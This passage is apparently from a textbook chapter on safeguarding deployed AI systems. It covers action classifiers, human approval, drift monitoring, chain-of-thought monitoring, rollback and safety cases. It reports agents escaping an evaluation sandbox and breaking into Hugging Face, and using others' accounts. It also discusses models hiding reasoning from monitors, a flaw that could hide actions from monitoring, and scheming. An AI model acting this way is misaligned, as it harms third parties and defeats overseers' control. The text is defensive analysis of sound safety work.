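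Many products combine fixed limits with a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this combination in Claude Code, its programming agent. The agent may read files freely and edit files inside the project, where the user can review and undo the changes. Most riskier actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to a classifier that decides whether the user authorised them. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

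The classifier has two stages. A fast filter blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower check of everything the filter blocks brings this down to 0.4%. But the slower check also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. In a set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the filter missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could be from about 9% to 30%.

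*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also reports injection attack tests that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company. No attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models with the safeguard on. However, only 0.09% succeeded with it off, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. The testers repeated each of 72 situations ten times. In the worst case, where the repeats add no new information, the absence of successful attacks only rules out a success rate above about 4%. A comparable safeguard made a clearer difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

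### A simpler controller that takes over

Blocking an action can be dangerous. An aircraft that stops steering will crash unless something else flies it. Kästner's chapter *Safety* recommends treating every trained model as an unreliable component, and describes a backup that takes over as one option. The *Simplex* design from control engineering is a strict form of this idea.

A Simplex system has two controllers and a switch. The complex controller, which may contain a trained model, normally runs the machine because it performs better. The other controller is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the machine safe if it takes over within a known range of states. The switch gives the simple controller control before the machine leaves that range.

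Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 metres per second and the simple controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres. If the switch needs 0.2 seconds to act, the vehicle travels another 2 metres, so the switch must start handing control to the simple controller at least 12 metres before the obstacle. Until then, the complex controller can stay in control, whatever mistakes it makes.

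The proof covers only what the simple controller and the switch can measure. Speed and distance are easy to measure, but a Waymo car also has to detect whether a school bus has its stop arm out. Dario and colleagues note that there is no straightforward alternative to a neural network for tasks like recognising objects in images. A simple braking controller that had to detect the stop arm would therefore depend on the same kind of model it is meant to protect against. The design also assumes that the simple controller has a safe state to aim for and that the car can brake as hard as expected, which it can't on ice.

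For other systems, the backup can be much less formal. If Duke's sepsis model failed, the hospital would still have the scripts that identify patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis. They give no early warning, but their behaviour is easy to check. Sending blocked biology requests to a weaker language model is even less formal, because nobody has proved that the weaker model is safe, though it has less information that could help an attacker.

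### Human approval

When no program can decide, designers usually ask a person. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount evidence against it. The clearest experiment in medicine is by Dratsch and colleagues, as reported in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

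| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong. The experiment used a simulated product and an unusually high error rate, so the exact figures don't apply to hospitals.

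The evidence on automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four used experts working on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the system's advice carefully. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected the AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra work.

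Repeated approval requests probably make people less likely to catch a dangerous command. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to work with its coding agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The company's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

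Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it was making the classifier the default. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, the condition under which the survey found the strongest bias. But real users approve 97% of the agent's individual requests and reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most individual requests are harmless, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few important decisions than to hundreds of small ones.

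Human approval works only if the person has enough time, information and authority:

- **Time.** A doctor who receives 100 uncertain cases in an eight-hour day has almost five minutes for each. If a distribution shift triples that number, the doctor has 96 seconds.
- **Information.** The person needs evidence other than the system's own account. Waymo's remote assistant, who wrongly answered "No" about the school bus, could only judge from what the car sent.
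- **Authority.** The person must be able to stop the action without having to justify every delay to a manager who counts them.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisation first and screen design second. It also argues that nobody can approve every action an agent takes during a long task. The practical alternative is to require approval only for actions that are hard or impossible to undo, and to rely on permission limits for the rest.

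### Adding up the layers

Since every safeguard fails sometimes, designers use several. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of dangerous cases. If their misses are independent, 1% of dangerous cases get past both. But if the second check misses half of the cases the first one missed, 5% get past both. Each check would have the same 10% miss rate either way, so designers can't tell from testing them separately how many cases would get past both.

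Anthropic's experiment shows how much people's misses can overlap with a classifier's. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. People rejected 13.6% of all the commands, so if their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have rejected about 16 of those 116. They actually rejected six, so adding a person to the classifier would have reduced the missed commands only from 116 to 110.

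Checks are more likely to fail together if they were trained on the same data or receive the same information. Anthropic therefore hides the agent's explanations from the classifier, so that a persuasive but mistaken justification can't mislead it. It also hides the web pages and files the agent has read. Two classifiers trained on the same examples are more likely to fail together even if different companies sell them.

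Relying on checks can also reduce the effort put into improving the model. An engineer told Heyn and colleagues that safety had moved "from the model to the monitor", when it should come from both. Halving the model's errors would also halve the number that get past the checks, provided the remaining errors are no harder to catch.

False alarms also add up. Five checks that each wrongly block 1% of harmless cases can together block almost 5%. Users who are blocked too often look for ways to avoid the checks. By June 2026, nearly half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval.

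## Monitoring the system and repairing it

A safeguard that works at release may stop working later because users find a way around it, the developer updates the model, or the system starts to receive different kinds of cases. *Monitoring* is any measurement of a system after release, whether continuous or occasional. It can reveal that a safeguard has stopped working, but it prevents harm only if somebody acts on the result in time.

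### What to record

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, distinguish six kinds of monitoring. Their report, which NIST published as AI 800-4, attaches a question to each kind. The last two columns are only illustrations, because what to record depends on the system:

| Kind | Question | Sepsis alarm | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Risk scores, alarms, and which patients turned out to have sepsis | Wrong answers in a sample of conversations |
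| Operations | Is the service steady? | Gaps and delays in the feed of patient records | Response times, failed tool calls |
| Human factors | Is it clear and useful to people? | How often physicians dismiss an alarm, and why | Complaints, corrections by users |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Who opened or changed the software | Blocked requests, attempts at prompt injection |
| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Whether each version had the approval it needed | Breaches of the terms of service |
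| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Sepsis deaths and antibiotic use across the hospital | Effects on users' health and work |

Duke's two monitoring pages cover operations and part of functionality. Neither would show that a telephone call went unanswered. A hospital can use its hazard list to choose what else to record. If the hazard is that a patient has sepsis and nobody who could treat it knows, the most useful number is the time between the patient first meeting the criteria and the first dose of antibiotics. That time rises whether the model is wrong, the data feed fails or nobody answers the telephone.

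Each entry should also record the model version, the threshold in use, and what staff did about the output. Otherwise, an analyst who sees errors rise in March can't tell whether the rise began with that month's model update.

### What practitioners lack

Rao and colleagues started with 23 papers in April 2025 and followed citations and suggestions until they had 87. They held three online workshops that spring: one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside experts, and one for 157 members of a NIST consortium. The report gives the total as over 250, but these figures add up to 216. Two reviewers then sorted the statements from the workshops and papers by subject.

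The result is a list of what practitioners find difficult. It doesn't test any monitoring method or estimate how many organisations have each problem. But the complaints are consistent, and the most basic is the lack of trusted standards. Participants did not know which tools anyone had checked, what to measure, or what to do when a measurement looked wrong. A universal standard couldn't set all the metrics, since a hospital and a bank need different ones, but it could specify what every log must contain.

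The other big gap is in sharing information. A developer may not know how people use its model unless the companies that build products on it share this information, and those companies have reasons not to. Logs contain personal data, contracts require confidentiality, and admitting a failure can lead to a lawsuit. Public incident databases use different criteria, and one participant complained that they depend heavily on news coverage. Without shared reports, a failure that affects one patient in each of fifty hospitals could look like an isolated case at each hospital.

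Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, in *Position*, want governments to collect and link this information so that people can trace a harm to the use of a particular model. They point to other industries that already share information this way. The main drawbacks are privacy concerns and paperwork, and participants in the NIST workshops complained about both.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature. Rao and colleagues think this may mean that researchers neglect the subject. The evidence is weak because the participants were not a random sample, but the Duke team's experience with its telephone calls suggests the same.

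### When the inputs drift

Outcomes take time to arrive, so many teams watch the inputs instead. A common measure is the *population stability index*. The analyst divides cases into groups and compares each group's share of the training data, t, with its share at run time, r:

PSI = Σ (r − t) × ln(r / t).

Suppose a sepsis model's patients have become older:

| Age | Training | Run time | Contribution |
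|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 50% | 35% | −0.15 × ln 0.70 = 0.0535 |
| 50 to 69 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 70 and over | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln 1.75 = 0.0839 |

The index is 0.137. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large change, so 0.137 is worth checking. These thresholds are conventions and have no fixed relation to harm. The index is also noisy in small samples. With ten groups and only 100 run-time cases, it would exceed 0.1 about a third of the time even if nothing had changed.

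The effect of the drift on patients depends on how often the model errs in each age group, so the same index of 0.14 can accompany an unchanged, higher or lower error rate. If the model errs in 2% of cases at every age, the change in ages doesn't affect the overall error rate. If it errs in 1% of cases in the youngest group, 2% in the middle group and 4% in the oldest, the overall rate rises from 1.9% to 2.35%. If those rates are reversed, it falls from 2.8% to 2.35%.

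Harm can also occur without any drift in the inputs. The physicians may stop answering calls about alarms, or an update may change the model's output for the same patients, as an update to GPT-4o changed how ChatGPT responded to users. An index calculated for one feature at a time also misses new combinations of features. For example, the share of elderly patients and the share of patients on a certain drug can both stay the same while far more elderly patients start taking the drug.

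To measure the damage itself, the hospital has to know how its cases turned out.

### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose a model was wrong in 2% of cases last year, and the hospital wants to notice if this rises to 3%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise (the power). The number of cases with known outcomes it needs in each period is

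n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is 0.02, p₂ is 0.03, and the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the power. This gives 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001, or about 3,800 cases before and another 3,800 after.

Detecting a rise to 4% would take only about 1,100 cases in each period. If the hospital already knows the old rate almost exactly from years of records, it needs about 1,750 new cases to detect the rise to 3%. To detect the same rise in a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, though, it would need about 38,000 patients overall in each period, so a fault can affect a small group for a long time before anyone can prove it statistically.

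Waiting for outcomes makes this worse. A system that handles 200 cases a day collects 3,800 in 19 days. If the hospital learns each outcome immediately, the model will have made about 38 more errors by then than at the old rate. If each outcome takes 90 days to arrive, the hospital notices the higher error rate after 109 days and about 220 extra errors. Paying people to label cases faster shortens the wait only if they can label a case before its outcome is known, for example when an expert can judge it from the record.

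Late labels also distort comparisons while they are still coming in. Patients who get worse quickly have an outcome sooner than those who recover slowly, so the newest month always looks different from older ones. A fair comparison uses the same length of follow-up for every case.

Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. A team that tests a new batch of data every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It can require stronger evidence each week or use methods designed for repeated checks, but with either approach, a real rise in failures takes longer to detect.

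### Outcomes that nobody learns

Some cases never get labeled. For example, a welfare office learns the truth about an application only if it investigates, and it investigates the ones its model flags.

Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 applications, and investigators find a problem in 50 of them. Nobody looks at the other 900. If 1% of those have a problem, the model flagged 50 of the 59 problem applications, or 85%. If 10% do, it flagged 50 of 140, or 36%. The office's records would be the same in both cases, so it can't tell from them which is true.

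The remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged applications. If the office checks 5% of them, each problem it finds represents about 20 among all the unflagged applications. But to show that no more than about 1% of them have a problem, it would have to check around 300 and find none. That is three times as many investigations as the flagged applications require, and nearly all would be of people who did nothing wrong. Having a caseworker reread the file without summoning anyone is much less intrusive but will miss some problems, so the office has to decide how much intrusion to accept for a more accurate estimate.

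A hospital can usually tell when its alarm has missed a patient with sepsis, because the patient gets visibly worse, but a lender never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

### Systems that change their own evidence

When people act on a system's warnings, they change the records that analysts later use to judge it. Suppose a sepsis alarm flags 100 patients who would all develop sepsis without treatment, and prompt treatment keeps 40 of them from meeting the diagnostic criteria. Those 40 correct alarms now appear in the records as false alarms. The model therefore looks less accurate when staff respond well, and retraining it on these records will lead it to rate similar patients as low risk.

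The error can also make an alarm look more accurate than it is. If the definition of sepsis in the records counts an order for a blood culture as a sign of infection, an alarm that prompts physicians to order cultures makes it more likely that the patient will be labeled as having sepsis and the alarm counted as correct.

In welfare, such a feedback loop can preserve an old bias. Suppose 5% of applications in each of two districts have a problem, but the office carries out 80 of its 100 investigations in the first district. It finds four problems there and one in the second. A model that learns from the number of problems found will send 80% of next year's investigations to the first district, where the office will again find four times as many. Every record is correct, so an auditor who checked the labels would pass the data set. Dividing the problems found by the number of investigations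 corrects the mistake, since it gives 5% in both districts. Real data is rarely so easy to correct, because the office seldom knows exactly why it chose each case.

Teams can reduce these problems by saving the model's score before anyone acts on it, then recording what staff did. An analyst can then at least compare patients who had the same score but got different treatment, though staff may have had good reasons for treating them differently. The most reliable solution is to introduce the alarm on different wards in random order and compare wards that have it with wards that don't have it yet. Teams have to do this before every ward depends on the alarm.

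Rao and colleagues list feedback between people and AI systems among the subjects with too little research. The workshop participants were also interested in how users change their behaviour, for example by phrasing questions differently once they learn what a chatbot responds to. When a developer trains a chatbot on its users' ratings, the chatbot also adapts to the users, so each changes the other.

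### Reading conversations

With a chatbot, there is often no later outcome that shows whether an answer was good, so the developer has to judge the conversations directly. The simplest way is to have people read a random sample. This works for common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If one conversation in 10,000 goes dangerously wrong, reviewers who read 1,000 have only about a one in ten chance of seeing any such case.

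Classifiers can select which conversations people review. Suppose there are a million conversations a day, 100 of which go dangerously wrong. A classifier that catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest gives the reviewers about 1,080 conversations. They do about as much work as before and find 80 cases. But the classifier is trained to recognise only certain faults, so the developer still needs to review a random sample of unflagged conversations to find new kinds, just as a welfare office needs to check applications it did not flag.

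Surveying users is cheaper but gives biased results. One workshop participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Surveys can also miss harm, because users may well be pleased with a chatbot that has flattered them into a bad decision.

People also tell chatbots things they would not want a stranger to read. Anthropic's tool Clio uses a language model to summarise conversations and group similar ones, so that analysts look at patterns instead of individual users. Rao and colleagues quote its developers, who describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. A summary of thousands of conversations reveals little about any one person, but for the same reason it can hide a failure that affected only a few. Clio is therefore better at showing what people use a chatbot for than whether it hurt anyone.

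The developers also acknowledge that Clio can't establish what a user intended, that its findings may not hold for other companies' systems, and that conversations do not reveal the full effects on society. For example, a chat log doesn't record the damage that bad advice causes after the conversation ends.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A monitor can read this text, called the *chain of thought*, and may catch a bad plan before the model carries it out. OpenAI relies heavily on this kind of monitoring for its agents. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the available reasoning, the agent's actions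 and the whole course of events. The company estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

The method assumes that the model has to write down its important thoughts and that it doesn't adjust the text to suit a reader. Both assumptions are getting weaker. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., OpenAI, 2026) examines how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes when it does reason in text. A model that can solve problems without written reasoning could also plan without leaving a written record.

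Better text prediction and some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text generated by other models can increase its control over the reasoning it does write. The researchers call the measures of both abilities imperfect, because a model that can hide its reasoning may not do so. They still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

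Artificial text can pass every check for accuracy and still make the finished model harder to supervise. Improving the data alone can't reverse the trend, because the purpose of pretraining is to improve prediction.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that developers agree on limits, based partly on how well a model predicts text, and not cross them until monitoring reaches a specific milestone, such as a successor to reading the chain of thought (*OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, The Free Press Journal). He argues that progress in pretraining could speed up sharply as soon as 2027 and that safety research probably won't keep pace. The proposal is sensible in principle because it ties the pace of development to the ability to supervise the resulting models. But a prediction score depends on the text used to test the model, so rival developers would first need a common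 test. If one of them ignored the limits, the others would also be under pressure to do so.

For now, companies can rely less on an agent's written reasoning and more on records of what it did. If the agent deletes a file, the records can show the deletion regardless of what the agent wrote about it. The drawback is that records reveal a harmful action only after it has happened, whereas the reasoning might have revealed the plan beforehand.

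### From a warning to a repair

The people who run the system should set *trigger levels* before release, specifying which measurements lead to which actions and who has the authority to take them. If they only start discussing what to do when a warning arrives, the warning will be of little use, because they will have reasons to wait and early evidence is nearly always ambiguous. Participants in the NIST workshops asked for trigger levels, and also for baselines, which are needed to identify deviations.

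Fast, crude signals should lead to different actions than slow, accurate ones. If a sepsis alarm normally goes off about 20 times a day, a day with fewer than seven alarms or more than 33 is unlikely to be chance, assuming the alarms are independent, so somebody should check the data feed that afternoon. A rise in missed cases takes weeks to establish, but once established, it justifies taking the model out of use.

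OpenAI's rule for its own agents is stricter than most. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. If the problem looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are paged. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is right when a mistake could be serious. However, the rule is only a stated aim, and a fast agent can do a lot in the hour that the two steps allow.

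*Rollback*, a return to the previous version, is often the quickest way to stop the harm. The hospital must prepare for it by keeping the old model, its threshold and the software that supplies its data, and by checking that they still work together. The old version may no longer suit the patients, particularly if the hospital has since changed its laboratory equipment. Rollback won't help if the fault lies outside the model. It also can't recall emails that an agent has already sent, and the developer of an open-weight model can't take back copies that others have downloaded.

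Once the harm has stopped, an analyst looks for the cause. A good first step is to run the failed cases through the old and new versions of the system. If both fail, the update did not cause the problem. The analyst then follows the case through the system, from the records to the model, the threshold, the screen and the person who should have acted. For example, a laboratory might rename a blood test, so that the software no longer recognises it and the model treats the missing result as normal. Retraining on better data would be a slow and unreliable way to fix that.

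The training data can still help at this stage. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams tried to find a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. A developer that keeps well-documented data has a better chance of explaining a failure it did not foresee.

A repair produces a new version of the system, so all the tests have to be repeated, including those the old version passed. Fixing one fault can make another worse, as when Amsterdam's correction for nationality widened the gap for parents.

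### Proof that the repair worked

Testing a repair on the cases that failed is necessary and quick. In July 2026, OpenAI described replaying situations in which a model working inside the company had taken unwanted actions, this time with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. But the set was small, and a developer who knows the past failures will almost inevitably design the repair around them.

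The real test of a repair is whether incidents recur in use, but a quiet period can be misleading. Suppose incidents have occurred at random about once a week. By the same arithmetic as for clean trials before release, three weeks without an incident are fairly good evidence that the repair had some effect. To show that the rate has fallen to a tenth or less, the team needs 30 weeks without one.

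A drop in failures after a repair is evidence that the repair worked only if the system is still doing the same work and someone is still checking for failures. A self-driving car's trouble with school buses, for example, will seem to disappear during the summer holidays because few school buses are running. It can remain unclear whether a repair worked long after it has been installed. Waymo issued a recall and installed a fix in every car, and a regulator later asked whether the fix had worked.

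It also helps to test the monitoring by adding known failures to the stream of cases and counting how many set off an alarm. Otherwise, a month without alarms could mean either that the system is safe or that the monitor is broken.

### July 2026

An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows what can happen when some of these steps are missing. The company was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. They were meant to stay in an isolated environment, but they got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

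| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent exchanging messages without permission and reaching the internet |
| 4–5 July | Agents cause an outage in an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and agents regain internet access |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an attack |
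| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first observation and the discovery that OpenAI's agents were behind the attack. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know what the other team's observation meant, so they repaired the service and let the tests resume. That was reasonable given what they knew, but it did not address the cause of the outage, which was that agents were doing things they were not supposed to be able to do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on.

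OpenAI also did not monitor every test that involved tools. It had concentrated on training runs and on models that its own staff used, which it considered the riskiest. It had also deliberately switched off some safeguards in this evaluation to find out what the models could do without them. OpenAI believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, though nobody outside the company has confirmed this. If OpenAI is right, it already had the protection and left it out where the models had the most freedom to misbehave.

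Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack before OpenAI, whose agents carried it out. OpenAI said in its first statement, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is compatible with the dates, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face had gone public. This is an extreme case of the information gap from the NIST study. Hugging Face had evidence of an attack and OpenAI had records of its agents, but neither company knew everything that had happened until somebody combined the two.

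### The pause and the conditions for resuming

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had driven most of the attack, and restricted access to it, according to an update to its 21 July statement (OpenAI, 2026). It also stopped its research systems from running leading models with code or internet tools, then examined each kind of work separately before letting it resume. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

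OpenAI set three kinds of conditions for resuming work. Training environments had to be better isolated from the internet and from each other. Monitoring had to cover all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also wanted stronger evidence that models behaved as intended throughout training. The first two conditions are fairly easy to check, but the announcement gives no figure for how much evidence would meet the third, so OpenAI was free to decide.

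OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, after the company had put the new requirements in place. It also describes a retest modelled on the incident, in which researchers took the hardest tasks from the original evaluation and gave the models a chance to target the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

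This large difference is good evidence of progress on that particular fault, but weaker evidence of good behaviour in general. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't calculate how often Astra might still do it. Astra's training had also especially emphasised staying within its authorised scope, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

In September another research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, says the company contained the incident and used the pause to strengthen its defences. This time it had teams of its own agents look for ways out of their restricted environment. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. Training resumed on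 1 October without internet access.

The September escape shows that the August repairs had not covered every way out, but they may still have fixed the faults they were meant to fix, since OpenAI attributes the escape to a configuration error. The second retest was better designed because agents searching freely can find faults that a replay of the July incident would miss. Blocking internet access is also more robust than asking the model not to use it, as long as the block holds.

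On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. This kind of weakness is particularly awkward because it removes the records that would show whether an agent had used it.

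The known extent of the problem had also grown. At the end of July, OpenAI said that models had used other people's accounts in a small number of cases. By late October, after reviewing past activity, it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. The two counts may not measure the same thing, and most of the later cases may be trivial. But OpenAI found many of them only by going back through old records, which is a reason to keep such records and to treat the first estimate after an incident as provisional.

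In November OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. The assessors can access training data, source code and the monitoring systems. This access should be enough to check whether a claimed repair works, provided the assessors are free to publish what they find.

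## Deciding on release under frameworks and laws

Whoever decides on release usually gets the hazard list, the data audit, the test results and the monitoring plan from different people. To judge whether these together show that the system is safe, the approver needs a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and their use has since spread to fields such as car-making and healthcare.

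### A safety case for a welfare tool

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. The evidence might be a test result, and the argument explains why it supports the claim.

The argument linking evidence to a claim is easy to leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning in between. A city could make the same mistake by claiming that its welfare tool is fair and citing only a bias check on the training data. It would also need to explain why corrected data should lead to fair decisions about next year's applicants, since corrected data did not lead to fair decisions in Amsterdam.

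Suppose a city wants a tool to choose which new welfare applications its caseworkers examine more closely. The main claim should be narrow, for example that version 3 of the tool, at its present threshold, is acceptably safe for this purpose from January to June. The city then breaks that down into claims it can check:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training records are correct and describe people like today's applicants | A model works best on cases like those it learned from | A relabelled sample and a comparison with current applicants | Data quality |
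| The tool flags at most 2% of sound applications, in every group checked | Live applications are the closest thing to real use | A silent run, with experts judging the files | Testing |
| It does no more harm than caseworkers alone | Both judge the same applications | Caseworkers' decisions during the silent run | Testing |
| A flag alone can't delay a payment | The tool has no access to the payment software | Failed attempts to stop a payment | Safeguards |
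| Staff dismiss most wrong flags | People who catch planted mistakes should catch real ones | A trial with planted wrong flags | Safeguards |
| The city will notice if the tool gets worse | A random sample includes the cases the tool missed | Trial checks of flagged and unflagged files | Monitoring |
| The city can return to the old process within a day | A rehearsal reveals missing staff or software | A rehearsed switch-off | Monitoring |

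Data quality directly supports only the first claim. It gives some support to the second, because good data are a reason to expect the result of the silent run to hold for later applicants. It does not support the last four.

The second claim also shows how a case can fail for one group. Suppose the silent run includes 1,000 sound applications and the tool flags 12 of them. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 1.9%, so the evidence supports the claim overall. But if 100 of those applicants belong to a minority and the tool flags one of them, the true rate for that group could be as high as 4.7%. The city can run the test longer, or leave that group's applications to caseworkers until it knows more.

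All seven claims have to be true. If an approver is 95% sure of each and the doubts are independent, they should be only about 70% sure of all seven (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). Certainty about the data would raise this to about 74%. To raise it much further, the city has to become more certain of the other six claims.

The comparison with caseworkers has a weakness that Lee and colleagues consider typical of AI. Developers often compare a system with an existing process that nobody certified. Showing that a system is no worse than the caseworkers is reassuring only if the caseworkers were good enough, and Amsterdam found that its own were biased. The results in the table also don't resolve the objection of Amsterdam's Participation Council that screening everyone was disproportionate. That requires an argument about values, which Lee and colleagues call normative, and the city council is a better place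 for it than a test report.

### What critics find missing

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming against its developers' intentions. To do so, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and to understand its own situation. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

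*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers after about four person-months of work. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, but they could not tell whether it was about the model alone or the model with its memory, tools and safeguards. The case covered "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition, such as losses above $1 billion from a single incident.

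The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had hidden anything. The example counts against the premise even though the outage was an accident and DeepMind's case is about deliberate sabotage, because a model could deliberately cause such an outage with only the same access and equally weak checks.

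The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, and some of the documents they did not find may exist inside the company. They could not tell whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide on release or meant it only as research.

The reviewers' point that a safety case can stop being valid over time is harder to answer. A model is more useful if it understands its situation and has some of the abilities that stealth requires, so the developer is working to add abilities that the safety case depends on the model lacking. The reviewers recommend that the case state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. For the welfare tool, that could be a rate of wrong flags above 2% for two months in a row. A new version of the tool or a change in the benefit rules should also invalidate the case.

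More broadly, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticizes most safety cases for the most capable AI models because they justify only the model's release, by arguing that the developer tested the finished model and found nothing alarming. In older industries, engineers add to the safety case from the first design until the system goes out of use. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the tests only confirm this.

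On this view, work on training data deserves more weight than it gets in a case built on final tests. A decision to filter out text about biological weapons, for example, would be part of the evidence from the start. But Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover what a large model can do only after training it, so they can't trace its behaviour to design decisions as an engine-maker can. The case for a language model therefore has to rely more on testing than the case for a welfare tool with 15 inputs, where evidence about design can show much more. The attack on Hugging Face supports the critics on timing, since it came from an internal evaluation and a safety case that began at release would have been too late.

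Models also change after approval. Many organisations build their systems on a language model that another company maintains, and Lee and colleagues note that the supplier may update it without notice. A city that approved a chatbot running on GPT-4o in early April 2025 could have had a more sycophantic one by the end of the month. A city can ask the supplier for a version that will not change, or repeat its tests after every update if it learns of the update in time.

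Lee and colleagues propose to keep the case current by linking its claims to live measurements. One piece of software would build the case and update it after each test, another would help regulators check it, and a registry would store every approved version. They illustrate the method with a government system for evaluating tenders. This software could keep the figures up to date, but a person would still have to judge whether the argument holds. For example, if applicants learn what the tool looks for and change how they fill in the form, a steady rate of flags no longer supports the same conclusion.

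### Voluntary frameworks and planned changes

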